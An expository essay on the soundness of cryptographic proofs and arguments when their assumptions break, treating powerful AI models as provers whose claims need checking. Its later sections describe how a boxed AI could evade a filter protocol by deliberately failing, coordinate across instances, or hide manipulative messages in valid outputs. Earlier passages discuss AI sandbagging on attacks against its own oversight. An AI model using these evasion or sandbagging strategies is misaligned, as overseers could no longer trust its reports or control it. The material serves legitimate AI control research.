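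- ChatGPT, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derived a similar attack on some structured forms of LWE. According to Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, the attack translates the problem into a network with N edges and solves it in time 2^O(N/√log N). Even if N is 2^64, √log N is only 8, and the method starts to pay off only at astronomical sizes.

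These results refute any assumption that the problems take fully exponential time. Many proofs assume less, for instance that no attack runs in 2^(n^0.9) steps. The results don't refute that weaker assumption, because N/√log N eventually exceeds N^0.9. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE that doesn't refute it either. In certain parameter ranges, the algorithm takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps, and ln ln n grows slowly, from just under 2 when n is 1,000 to about 3 when n is a billion.

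The refutation also does not weaken the case against very short statistically sound proofs for all of NP, because public-coin proofs of that kind would imply a satisfiability algorithm far faster than the new one.

### The lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal research version of its model Claude. One describes a quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

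The attack exploits the algebraic structure that makes practical lattice schemes efficient. These schemes work with k-tuples of polynomials of degree below n, where n is a power of two. For fixed k, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, far fewer than earlier attacks need when n is enormous. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get more security by raising k, which makes the new attack much slower. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers who saw the results early, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of these standards to do nothing for now.

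Lattice-based arguments such as LaBRADOR also use structured lattices, but typically with small n, so the current attack poses no practical threat to them. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not say whether they will make practical systems easier to break. The SNARGs of Choudhuri, Jain and Jin are less exposed because they can use unstructured LWE. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on either structured or unstructured ones.

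### Weaknesses without published details

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography during tests of unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, fixing software won't remove them. The companies said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They did not name the broken systems and are withholding their methods.

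Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had been briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). Outsiders have tried to infer the rest from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on December 2. Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. The advisory also gives priority to finding and replacing pairings, according to Le Fil IA's *Filippo Valsorda déduit de l'avis de la NSA que les courbes elliptiques* (2026). A New York Times report based on unnamed sources also places the weakness in elliptic curves. The report dates Anthropic's finding to October and says that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November,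 according to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026).

If these inferences are right, arguments based on elliptic curves face the greatest risk. A prover that could compute discrete logarithms on a pairing curve could recover τ and forge proofs. But there is no public evidence that the method works on those curves, or of how much computation it needs on any curve. Nothing in the announcements suggests a weakness in standard hash functions.

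The table shows the status of the main families of arguments in early December 2026. The first three are in wide use, while lattice-based arguments are only beginning to leave the research stage.

| Family and example | What soundness rests on | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based (Groth16) | Discrete logarithms and stronger assumptions on pairing curves; nobody keeps the setup secret | A large quantum computer would break it; the undisclosed weakness may affect it |
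| Discrete-log based, without pairings (Bulletproofs) | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | The same two threats, but no setup secret |
| Hash-based (STARKs) | A hash function that behaves like a random oracle; often a proximity-gap conjecture | No practical attack known on SHA-256; strongest conjectures refuted |
| Structured lattices (LaBRADOR) | Short solutions to equations between polynomials are hard to find | Quantum attack at enormous sizes only |
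| Unstructured lattices (SNARGs from LWE) | LWE | Slightly subexponential attack in some parameter ranges |

### Public attacks and private knowledge

The last column lists only published results. A soundness theorem requires an upper limit on what a prover can achieve in t steps, but a published attack gives only a lower limit. For example, Pollard's rho can break P-256 in 2^128 operations. Designers who use 2^128 in a security estimate are assuming that no prover has a faster attack.

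Attackers have sometimes had better methods than the public knew about. The IBM designers of the DES cipher knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it about sixteen years later. In 2012 researchers found that the Flame spyware had used a certificate forged with an MD5 collision, which Flame's makers had found with a technique unknown to the public.

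Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that something similar happened with elliptic curves. In 2015, the NSA dropped P-256 from its list of algorithms for top-secret information, which would make sense if it already knew of an attack that takes a lot of computing power. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with the British agency's description of the discovery as new. But outsiders can't rule it out, since an agency with such an attack would have had good reason to keep it secret.

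The models that found the weaknesses in 2026 are the kind of prover whose claims people want to check. If the New York Times report is accurate, a verifier that used a 256-bit curve to check one of these models' claims would, for weeks in the autumn, have relied on a problem the model could attack, while every public estimate was still that an attack would take 2^128 operations.

CIRG asks AI companies to publish the attacks they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort each attempt took. Publishing these results would add failed private attacks to the public evidence. The results would be most informative about models no stronger than those tested, and only if those models really tried, because a model asked to break the hash function its own oversight depends on can fail on purpose.

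## What survives when an assumption fails

A soundness theorem does not bound the chance of successful cheating by a prover that can do what the theorem assumes to be infeasible. In some protocols the verifier may still be fairly safe, because a prover that has broken an assumption once may be unable to use the result in the parts of the proof that the verifier checks. In others, knowing a single number lets the prover forge a proof of any claim.

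### One collision or a billion

The reduction for Kilian's protocol turns a successful cheat into a hash collision, but a prover that has a collision may still be unable to cheat. In the earlier example, the verifier checks a PCP of 2^30 bits with 20 three-bit tests. Without collisions, a false claim passes with probability at most 0.501^20, or about one in a million.

If the prover finds two random strings with the same hash, the collision is almost certainly useless. A Merkle tree hashes only symbols and pairs of hashes, and the prover has to know what lies beneath each hash it opens. Two random strings almost never meet these conditions. If every hash input is labelled with its place in the tree, as Chiesa and Yogev recommend, even a collision that does meet them raises the prover's chance of proving a false claim to at most two in a million.

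With these labels, the prover needs a separate collision for each position that it wants to be able to open as either 0 or 1. Let μ be the share of such positions, and suppose each bit the verifier reads is equally likely to come from anywhere in the text. The prover passes a test only if the fixed text passes it or at least one of the three bits is open to change, so its chance of passing all 20 tests is at most

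(0.501 + 3μ)^20.

| Positions the prover can open both ways | Collisions needed | Highest chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 11 million | 3 in a million |
| 10% | 107 million | 1.2% |
| All | 1.07 billion | 100% |

A machine that found one useful collision a second would need 34 years to prepare the last row, and a thousand such machines would need 12 days. Without the labels, a single suitable collision would be enough.

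The prover has to prepare collisions before it sends the root. It would need far less preparation if it could find second preimages, which are different inputs with the same hash as a given input. It could then commit to any text, wait for the coins, and change one bit in each test that the text fails, which takes at most 20 second preimages. Finding second preimages is harder than finding collisions, and nobody has published a practical way to do it even for MD5.

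Some protocols are designed to tolerate collisions and need only multi-collision resistance: a prover may find a few inputs with the same hash, but no more than a set number. *Distributional Collision Resistance Beyond One-Way Functions* (2021) notes that this is enough for commitments that take less communication than sending the committed string. *Quantum Algorithm for the Multicollision Problem* (2019) lists other uses, including a three-message zero-knowledge argument.

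For many hash functions, though, the weaker assumption offers little extra safety. Functions such as MD5 and SHA-256 process a message block by block, feeding the result of each step into the next. Joux's *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions. Application to Cascaded Constructions* describes an attack that finds two colliding first blocks, then two second blocks that collide when they follow the common result. Combining either first block with either second block gives four messages with the same hash. Repeating this for t rounds gives 2^t such messages for only t times the work of finding one collision, so 20 collisions give a prover more than a million messages that share a hash.

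### A secret that opens every commitment

The polynomial commitment that many SNARKs use can fail more abruptly. The commitment encodes f(τ), where τ is the setup's secret. To show that f(z) = y, the prover sends an encoded number q, and the verifier checks that q(τ − z) = f(τ) − y. Soundness requires that nobody can open one commitment to two different values at the same point. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg call this property evaluation binding in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*.

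They prove it on the assumption that nobody who sees the encoded powers of τ can find a number c together with the encoding of 1/(τ + c). Suppose a prover did open a commitment at z to both y and y′, with proofs that encode q and q′. Both pass the check, so

q(τ − z) + y = q′(τ − z) + y′, and therefore (q − q′)/(y′ − y) = 1/(τ − z).

The prover can compute the encoding of the left-hand side from its two proofs, which violates the assumption with c = −z.

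A break of this kind does limited damage. A prover that has the encoding of 1/(τ − z) can open every commitment at z to any value by subtracting a suitable multiple of that encoding from the honest proof. The encoding doesn't help at other points, and the verifier picks its point at random from a field with around 2^254 elements. Even if the prover had a million such encodings, the probability that the verifier picks a point where one of them helps would be below 10^−70.

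Whoever learns τ can forge at practically every point. In the earlier example modulo 101, f(X) = X² + 1 and τ = 5, so the commitment encodes 26. Suppose the verifier asks for the value at 7, which is really 50. To claim 0, the forger computes

(26 − 0)/(5 − 7) = 88,

and to claim 1 it computes (26 − 1)/(5 − 7) = 38. Both pass, since 88 × (−2) leaves the remainder 26 modulo 101 and 38 × (−2) leaves 25. The same division works for all 101 values and for every point except 5, the secret itself.

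The forger does not need a polynomial, because it can send any commitment, wait for the challenge, and then supply whatever values make the argument's other checks pass. It needs only one number to do this, while a Merkle prover would need about a billion collisions. Asking more questions or using a larger field would not stop the forger.

Public parameters can also cause an abrupt failure even if τ stays secret. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-7167 Detail*, until an upgrade in October 2018, key generation for the cryptocurrency Zcash produced extra elements that let a cheating prover skip a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

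If τ leaks, users can replace it. In *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*, alinush explains that anyone can pick a random number Δ and convert the parameters for τ into parameters for τΔ. With τ = 5 and Δ = 7, the new secret is 35, which a thief who knows only the 5 doesn't have. The replacement protects future proofs if the person who picked Δ destroys it. It doesn't help against a prover that can compute discrete logarithms, because that prover can find the 35 too.

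### Before or after the break

The time at which a prover gains an ability can matter as much as the ability itself. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) sort quantum attacks by how much time the attacker has. An "on-spend" attack has to finish while a transaction is waiting for confirmation. An "at-rest" attack has days or longer to work on a key that has been public for some time. An "on-setup" attack needs to compute the secret behind fixed public parameters only once, after which anyone who has the secret can forge on an ordinary computer.

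An interactive argument with fresh parameters gives the prover about as little time as an on-spend attack. Suppose the verifier picks a new random point on a 256-bit curve for each session, and the prover can cheat only by finding its discrete logarithm. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer would take 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the work depends only on the curve, so the machine can do it beforehand and needs 9 to 12 minutes once it sees the point. Eleven prepared machines working together would be about 6.5 times as fast, but would still need at least 80 seconds. A verifier that ends the session after one minute would be safe from these machines, though not from a later, faster design.

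Nothing the prover learns after the session can change the verdict. An attack discovered a year later matters only if this prover could have carried it out during the session. The verifier can't easily pass its confidence on to others, because someone who sees only the record can't tell whether the verifier's coins were tossed after the prover's messages or the two colluded to write the whole conversation.

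A one-message proof has no reliable date. After a break, a forger can prove a false claim and present the proof as ten years old, so verifiers can no longer trust honest old proofs either. Timestamping the claim and its proof before the break, for example by printing their hash in a newspaper, solves this problem. To backdate a forgery, the forger would then need one that matches the printed hash. A digital signature on the same elliptic curve would not work as a timestamp, because whoever forged the proof could also forge the signature.

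The cut-off is the day somebody first had the ability, which may be long before anyone announces it. Fortune (2019) reports that four Zcash insiders knew about the flaw in the parameters and included the fix in a planned upgrade without telling anyone else. Outsiders learned of the flaw months later.

Babbush and colleagues withheld the quantum circuits for their attack to prevent misuse. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they have circuits of the stated sizes for adding points on the curve. The proof is a Groth16 SNARK, which itself relies on elliptic curves. A quantum computer able to attack the SNARK's curve could be used to forge such a proof, so its value as evidence depends on its date. Because no such machine existed in the spring of 2026, the possibility of forgery doesn't undermine a copy that readers saved then.

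Some protections work only if people prepare them before the assumption fails. Zcash stores each private sum of money as a commitment, and a prover that can compute discrete logarithms could open an existing commitment to a different amount. Documentation from Zcash (2026) describes a new format in which the commitment's randomness is derived from the amount, the recipient and the other contents. If the discrete-logarithm assumption fails, a future recovery protocol can require owners to prove that they derived the randomness this way. A forger could still find other amounts and random values that fit the commitment, but each random value would also have to be the one derived from the forged contents.

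### Requiring two arguments

A verifier can hedge by requiring two arguments for the same claim, such as one based on hash functions and one based on lattices, and accepting only if both pass. The combination is sound if either argument is. If a prover can get a false claim past both verifiers, an attacker can target the hash-based argument alone by running that prover and playing the lattice verifier's part. The attacker succeeds at least as often as the prover fools both verifiers, so if the hash-based argument is sound, the prover can only rarely fool both.

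This reasoning bounds the combined error by the smaller of the two errors, but it doesn't justify multiplying them. The honest prover also has to run both systems, and a fault in either can make the verifier reject a true claim.

The hedge protects only against flaws the arguments don't share. If both use the same circuit, a missing equation like the one in Zcash makes both accept the same false result. The claim being proved can also introduce a shared weakness. For example, "The database with this root contains this record" depends on the hash function that produced the root, whichever arguments the prover uses.

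Designers can also combine two hash functions F and G by writing F(M) followed by G(M). Two messages collide under the combination only if they collide under both functions, so it resists collisions as long as either function does. Cryptographers also expected the combination to be stronger than either function alone. If each output is 160 bits, a collision search on one function takes about 2^80 steps, and they expected a search on the combined 320 bits to take about 2^160.

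Joux showed that an attacker can find a collision in the pair in about 2^87 steps if F works block by block. The attacker finds 80 successive collisions in F, which gives 2^80 messages with the same F-hash, and there is a good chance that two of them also share a 160-bit G-hash. The attack works even if G is a random oracle. If F has a fast collision attack, finding a collision in the pair takes little more work than finding one in G alone. Dinur's *New Attacks on the Concatenation and XOR Hash Combiners* describes the pair as no better against collisions than a single strong function.

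The attack needs messages at least 80 blocks long, but the inner nodes of a Merkle tree hash only a few blocks. Joux found a similar obstacle in every published scheme he examined. However, a verifier that asks for two separate trees over the same text, one built with F and one with G, is still vulnerable. The prover can prepare collisions at 80 places in the F-tree, which gives it 2^80 texts with the same F-root, and then search for two that also share a G-root. If the search succeeds, the prover still has only those two texts to choose from.

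### Why independence is hard to establish

Suppose the verifier checks two arguments that rest on different assumptions, and gives each assumption a 1% chance of failing against a particular prover. If the failures are independent, the chance that both assumptions fail is 1 in 10,000. But if a prover that can break one can usually break the other, the chance is close to 1 in 100, and the second argument adds almost no assurance.

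People usually call two problems independent when nobody knows how to turn a solution of one into a solution of the other. Some theorems rule out any black-box reduction between two kinds of assumption. They show that one assumption can hold while the other fails when everyone has access to a suitable oracle, but they don't show that the concrete problems in use are unrelated.

Computational assumptions that seem unrelated can fail together. The best classical attacks on factoring and on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms have little in common, but Shor's quantum method solves both problems. The new algorithms of autumn 2026 for satisfiability, factoring, elliptic curves and structured lattices also grew out of a single method. A prover that is better at mathematics than its checkers is the one most likely to know of a connection they have missed. An efficient algorithm for all of NP would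 break every argument that relies on a computational assumption, so no two such assumptions are strictly independent.

### Fallbacks that need no assumption

The simplest fallback is to send the whole certificate. This may be quick for a satisfying assignment, a schedule or a relabelling of a graph, since 10 megabytes takes less than a second to send at 100 megabits per second. However, the verifier has to read the whole certificate, and the prover can't keep it secret. For a theorem, the certificate is a formal proof that a small program can check. Someone has to find that proof and write it out in full, which may be far more work than becoming convinced of the theorem.

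To keep its certificate secret, a prover can use a commitment that binds every prover and relies on an assumption only for secrecy. Babbush and colleagues contrast two schemes based on discrete logarithms. A quantum computer could open a Pedersen commitment in more than one way, but it could only uncover the hidden value in an ElGamal commitment. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson built statistically sound zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP from commitments that bind every prover. These proofs are longer than the certificate, and if the assumption were later broken, anyone who had recorded the proof could learn the secret.

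For a long computation, the verifier can use a doubly-efficient interactive proof without commitments, but this takes many rounds with a live verifier and saves work only when the computation has few layers or little memory. For computations that consult an outside source, Chen and colleagues give both a statistically sound protocol and an argument. In the earlier example, with 1,000 layers and 10 stages of consultation, the statistically sound protocol takes 10,000 rounds, or more than eight minutes at 50 milliseconds per round. If the input has 10,000 bits and the computation consults the source a million times, tolerating one wrong answer in a thousand, the verifier does about 10 million steps of work in that protocol and 11,000 in the argument, leaving out logarithmic factors and security parameters. If the source is instead a low-degree polynomial whose exact values the computation needs,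 Chen and colleagues offer only an argument.

| Type of claim | Fallback | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate exists | Send all of it | Communication and reading time grow with its length; no secrecy |
| The prover knows a certificate it wants to hide | Zero-knowledge proof with commitments that bind everyone | Longer than the certificate; secrecy rests on an assumption |
| A theorem is true | Formal proof | The prover must write out every step |
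| A computation with few layers or little memory gave this result | Doubly-efficient interactive proof | A live verifier, many rounds, extra work for the prover |
| A computation that needs about as much memory as time gave this result | Run it again | No saving |
| A computation that tolerates a few wrong answers from an outside source gave this result | Statistically sound protocol of Chen and colleagues | More rounds, more queries, a slower verifier |
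| No solution exists | Sum-check on the whole formula, or a full refutation | About 2^n work for a prover with n variables, or a refutation that may be exponentially long |

### Whether anyone would notice

A forged proof can look exactly like an honest one. In the polynomial commitment, only one value of q passes the check for a given commitment, point and claimed value, so a forger who knows τ sends an ordinary-looking number. With a Merkle tree, a forger who opens one position in two ways reveals a collision that anyone can verify. But two sets of 60 random positions among 2^30 have only about a three in a million chance of overlapping. Asking about the same positions again doesn't help, since the forger can repeat its earlier answers.

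People may therefore notice only the consequences. Babbush and colleagues describe how someone who knew the secret behind Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin, could withdraw more than they had paid in, and nobody would notice until the common pool was empty.

Zcash limits such losses by keeping accounts outside the proof system. Its public ledger records how much money has entered and left each private pool, and the network refuses withdrawals beyond what went in. After the flaw in the Orchard pool became known, developers closed that pool to new money and opened a successor, Ironwood, as ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains. Withdrawals from the old pool could reveal any earlier counterfeiting. Suppose people paid in 4 million coins and a forger added 1 million. If everyone tried to withdraw, the network would refuse the last million. But if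 the owners of a million genuine coins had lost their keys, all the remaining withdrawals would go through and the forgery would go undetected. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, partly because few people had the skill to find it.

A verifier can look for forgeries by applying a stronger check to a random sample of the claims it has accepted. If it demands the full certificate for 1% of them, a prover that forged 300 accepted claims escapes detection with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A prover that forged only one important claim escapes 99% of the time.

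Public challenge problems, such as a large number to factor or a discrete logarithm to find, seem to offer a direct test. But solving one costs a capable forger its advantage, since everyone would stop relying on the broken assumption, and failing costs it nothing. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover can break the assumption. If a capable prover would always solve the challenge, a failure lowers that figure to zero. If it would hide its ability nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the figure only to

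(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%.

If it would always hide it, the figure stays at 10%, however many challenges the prover fails.

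## What an accepted claim entitles an agent to believe

A soundness error of 2^−40 means that if a claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 2^−40. The probability that an accepted claim is false can be much higher. For example, if a prover submits only false claims, the verifier will hardly ever accept one, but every claim it does accept will be false.

### From soundness error to belief

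To find the probability that an accepted claim is false, the verifier needs two more numbers. One is p, the probability it gave the claim before the protocol began. The other is c, the probability that this prover gets the claim accepted if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(false | accepted) / P(true | accepted) ≤ (1 − p)/p × ε/c.

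Suppose the odds are a million to one against the claim, ε is 2^−40, and the prover always succeeds with true claims. The right-hand side is 10^6 × 9.1 × 10^−13, so the probability that the accepted claim is false is at most about one in 1.1 million. That is still good evidence, but the bound is a million times larger than ε. If the odds against the claim were a trillion to one, the bound would be 48%, so the accepted claim could be almost as likely to be false as true. Squaring the error to 2^−80 would bring the risk below one in a trillion.

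The value of p must reflect the claims this prover chooses to submit, which may be false much more often than a random sample. A low c also weakens the bound. If the prover proves only one true claim in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times weaker than if it proved all of them.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, takes p, the probability assigned to a mathematical claim, to be a degree of belief. This conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which requires a rational person to be certain of everything that follows from what they are certain of, and so would leave no room for doubt about whether a large number is prime. Easwaran discusses two repairs, one of which assigns probabilities only to sentences that the person can grasp, and considers neither of them final.

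Easwaran's main example is the Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers. To test a number n, a computer picks smaller numbers at random and checks whether each is a "witness", a number with a property that proves n composite. A prime has no witnesses, but if n is composite, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses. A composite therefore passes 20 trials with probability at most 4^−20, or 2^−40. About one in 693 random thousand-bit numbers is prime, so a random number of that size that passes 20 trials is composite with probability at most about 6 × 10^−10. Each further trial it passes divides the odds that it is composite by at least four, so even a very sceptical tester needs few trials.

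### When repetition stops helping

With an argument, the verifier also has to allow for the possibility that its assumption is false for this prover. Let α be the probability that the prover can forge proofs at will. Then

P(accepted | false) ≤ ε + α.

The table assumes odds of a thousand to one against the claim and a prover that succeeds with every true claim. It also assumes, generously, that repetition lowers an argument's error as fast as an interactive proof's.

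| Soundness error ε | Chance that an accepted claim is false, if α = 0 | The same, if α is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 49% | 49% |
| 2^−20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2^−40 | 9 × 10^−10 | 0.1% |
| 2^−80 | 8 × 10^−22 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 20 repetitions of a test with error 1/2, almost all the remaining risk comes from α, the chance that the prover can break the assumption, and more repetitions don't reduce it. Setting α at one in a million is also optimistic for a prover that is much better at mathematics than the people who chose the assumption. If α is one in a thousand and the prior odds against the claim are a million to one, an accepted claim may still be false with probability 99.9%. Acceptance is then mainly evidence that the prover has broken the assumption.

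Interactive proofs have a lower limit too, because the verifier's code or the proof of the soundness theorem may contain a mistake. Easwaran points out that anyone who relies on the Miller-Rabin test should allow for the possibility of an error in Rabin's proof that it works. Audits and machine-checked proofs reduce this risk, but reducing α requires evidence about what the prover can do, which is much harder to get.

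### Who else can rely on the verdict

A written proof convinces anyone who checks it, no matter who supplied it. Thaler calls such proofs transferable in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022). An interactive proof may not be transferable, because an outsider can't tell from its record whether the prover gave each answer before learning the next challenge.

Forging such a record is easy. In the earlier sum-check example, the true sum is 12 and the prover claims 13. A forger first writes down the challenges 3, 5 and 4, and then composes a first message to suit them:

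8X³ + 2X + 1 − (X − 3)/5.

The forged polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, as the check requires, and at X = 3 it equals 223, the same as the honest polynomial. The forger copies the rest of the record from an honest run, and every check passes. Yael Kalai describes a similar trick in an MIT lecture, for a protocol about whether a graph has a cycle through all its points. A forger who chooses the result of the verifier's coin toss first can then prepare a commitment that passes the check for that result, without knowing whether the cycle exists.

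Suppose an agent questions a prover for a day, accepts a claim and saves the record, and is then replaced by a new version that inherits only the files. To rely on the record, the successor has to believe that its predecessor ran the right program, tossed each coin at random after the relevant answer arrived, and reported its failed runs. It also has to believe that nobody has altered the files since. If the prover helped to write the successor, or could reach its storage, the prover may have fabricated the whole record.

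Let τ be the probability that the predecessor's record is unreliable in one of these ways. For the successor, τ plays the same role as α in an argument, and it adds up over generations. If each of 100 handovers has a 1 in 10,000 risk, the total risk is about 1%. A formal proof, like those the suggester-verifier agent requires, doesn't have this problem because every successor can recheck it.

Demski studies when an agent can trust a successor it builds or becomes. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski prefers probabilistic results to attempts to prove logically that every action is safe. On that view, a small risk at each handover could be acceptable, but the successor still needs a way to estimate τ.

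The successor can avoid relying on the record by running the protocol again with its own coins, if the prover is still available and cooperates. Or the predecessor can take its challenges from a source that outsiders can check, for example by publishing each of the prover's messages and using the next draw of a public lottery as the challenge. The successor would then have to trust the lottery and the publication dates, but not its predecessor's coins. This second method works only for public-coin protocols, and the triangle-counting protocol would need 30 draws.

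The random draw must come after the prover has fixed its claim and its message. Easwaran considers testing numbers for primality with a fixed public list, such as successive digits of π, so that readers could be sure the author had not picked the trial numbers. But an author who knows the list in advance could still search for a composite number that passes the test.

One-message arguments transfer without any of this. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare gives this as a reason to want them, since someone who wants to convince the whole world can't hold a conversation with every person in it. Every successor can check the same message, but the prover may have tried many forgeries in private, and soundness rests on a computational assumption. The successor therefore accepts the risk α instead of τ. If the agent's storage is secure and the prover is very strong, τ may well be the smaller risk.

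### Whether probabilistic proofs give knowledge

Philosophers have debated a similar issue since 1997, when Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, meaning no good reason connected with finding the truth. One example was a test for whether a network has a path that visits every point exactly once. A chemist represents the points and links by strands of DNA and mixes many copies, which join into longer strands representing paths. If none of these represents a path that visits every point exactly once, the network very probably has no such path. Fallis (1998), in *more on probabilistic proofs*, was inclined to think that even the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results confirmed by probabilistic methods.

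The case for this view starts from the fact that ordinary proofs can be wrong. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, recalls that mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, and that two groups of topologists proved contradictory results without anyone being able to find the mistake in either proof. Mathematicians also accept that a number is prime if someone has divided it by every number from 2 up to its square root and found no divisor. For a large number, this takes so many calculations that a slip is more likely than in the Miller-Rabin test, which adds a risk of error by chance that the tester can make as small as they like. A preference for certainty therefore can't explain why mathematicians accept the less reliable method and reject the more reliable one. Nor can a wish for understanding, because a long series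 of divisions explains little.

Easwaran accepts all this for a mathematician working alone, but argues that a community has a reason to prefer transferable proofs. An expert can become convinced by a transferable proof just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. A list of 100 non-witnesses, published as evidence that a number is prime, isn't transferable. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a large composite number may fail to be witnesses, so a dishonest author could find 100 of them. If authors publish only transferable proofs, the community can recheck old results when its standards of rigour change. Easwaran doesn't insist that this benefit justifies the current practice, since other sciences manage with experiments that readers can check only by repeating them.

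Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the random trials themselves. Written proofs also leave work to the reader. For example, a proof may state that 3/10 is less than 4/13, which readers can check by cross-multiplying or comparing decimals. Jackson considers "The Miller-Rabin test will confirm that this number is prime" the same kind of instruction.

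That is a good answer for prime numbers, because anyone with a computer can repeat the test. It is weaker for interactive proofs, because repeating the test requires the prover. If the prover has been switched off or now refuses to answer, the successor can rely only on its predecessor's report. Easwaran's distinction therefore matters more here than in the case it was designed for.

In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami raises a different objection. In an urn, either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. Someone draws 20 balls, putting each back, and all are white. If this person knows that every ball is white, they also know that the next ball won't be black. But their evidence is purely statistical, like the evidence that a particular lottery ticket will lose, and most epistemologists deny that anyone can know from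 the odds alone that a ticket will lose. The Miller-Rabin test has the same structure, with witnesses in place of black balls.

Easwaran had already noted a difference from lotteries. The test would almost certainly give a different result if the number were composite, whereas a ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses. Hamami agrees that this difference improves the evidence that the number is prime. It doesn't improve the evidence about the next ball, because the person would expect a white one even if a black one were next.

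An agent that chooses actions by expected utility can ignore Hamami's objection, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but not Easwaran's, which concerns who is entitled to use them. *Transferable and fixable proofs* argues that transferability is too strict a standard, because mathematicians accept some proofs that contain real but fixable mistakes. It proposes a weaker standard called corrigibility.

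### Which correct answer the prover gives

A prover can still influence an agent that is certain of an accepted claim, because if a problem has many correct solutions, the prover chooses which one to send. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagines a hostile AI, far more intelligent than its users, that can communicate only through a filter. A valid proof of a theorem might also contain a message that manipulates its readers, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

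Christiano's plan was to leave the AI no choice of solution. Each question goes to a new instance of the AI, which has ten minutes to give the filter a proof of the required form. The filter checks the proof, discards it, and reports only whether the instance succeeded. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the timing carries no message. Instances that succeed are released into a place where they can't affect the world, and the others are destroyed. The plan assumes that each instance cares more about its own release than about anything else.

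The users first ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until an instance succeeds. They then find the proof one bit at a time. Suppose the shortest proofs have four bits, and the valid ones are 0101, 0110 and 1100.

1. Is there a proof that begins with 0? Yes.
2. With 00? No, so it begins with 01.
3. With 010? Yes.
4. With 0100? No, so the proof is 0101.

The users end up with the shortest proof the AI can find, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano sketches a much faster version. It finds the length by binary search, then adds random conditions that each rule out about half of the remaining proofs. A second binary search finds how many conditions leave just one proof, which the filter can then let through whole. For a proof a trillion bits long, the faster version takes about 80 questions.

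The answer "no" is the weak point, because an instance can pretend to fail even though it can't fake success. This lets the AI choose which proof the users get, although the instance that pretends to fail is destroyed. If the AI prefers 1100, the first instance can withhold the proofs that begin with 0. The users then conclude that the proof begins with 1, and the later instances give them 1100.

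Christiano replied to commenters that no instance would make this sacrifice, because nothing the others did later could make up for losing its own release. Several commenters thought that the instances might cooperate even without communicating. The instances run the same program, so each can predict what the others will do, and the program in effect makes one decision for all of them. The program might commit to a joint plan before any instance knows whether it will be one of the losers. An instance might also expect that an AI which gained control of the world could undo its punishment. Christiano eventually agreed and added to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

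### Proving that there is no earlier answer

The plan depended on incentives because the AI could not prove a "no". One commenter suggested that the AI also prove that its solution was the shortest. Christiano doubted that it could, and short written proofs of this kind probably don't exist in general.

Interactive proofs remove this obstacle. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a proposal from 2022, keeps the filter and the bit-by-bit search but requires evidence for both answers. The AI must support a "yes" with a certificate, as before, and a "no" by convincing a verifier inside the filter that no certificate of the required form exists. This second claim lies in PSPACE, so it has an interactive proof.

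In the four-bit example, the AI can no longer steer the users to 1100 by not mentioning the proofs that begin with 0. It would have to prove the false claim that no such proofs exist, and it would succeed with probability at most the soundness error. For a certificate of a million bits, the users need at most about a million "no" answers. If the soundness error is 2^−40 for each answer, the probability that the AI gets any false "no" accepted is at most about one in a million. This bound holds whatever the AI's motives are and whether or not its instances cooperate.

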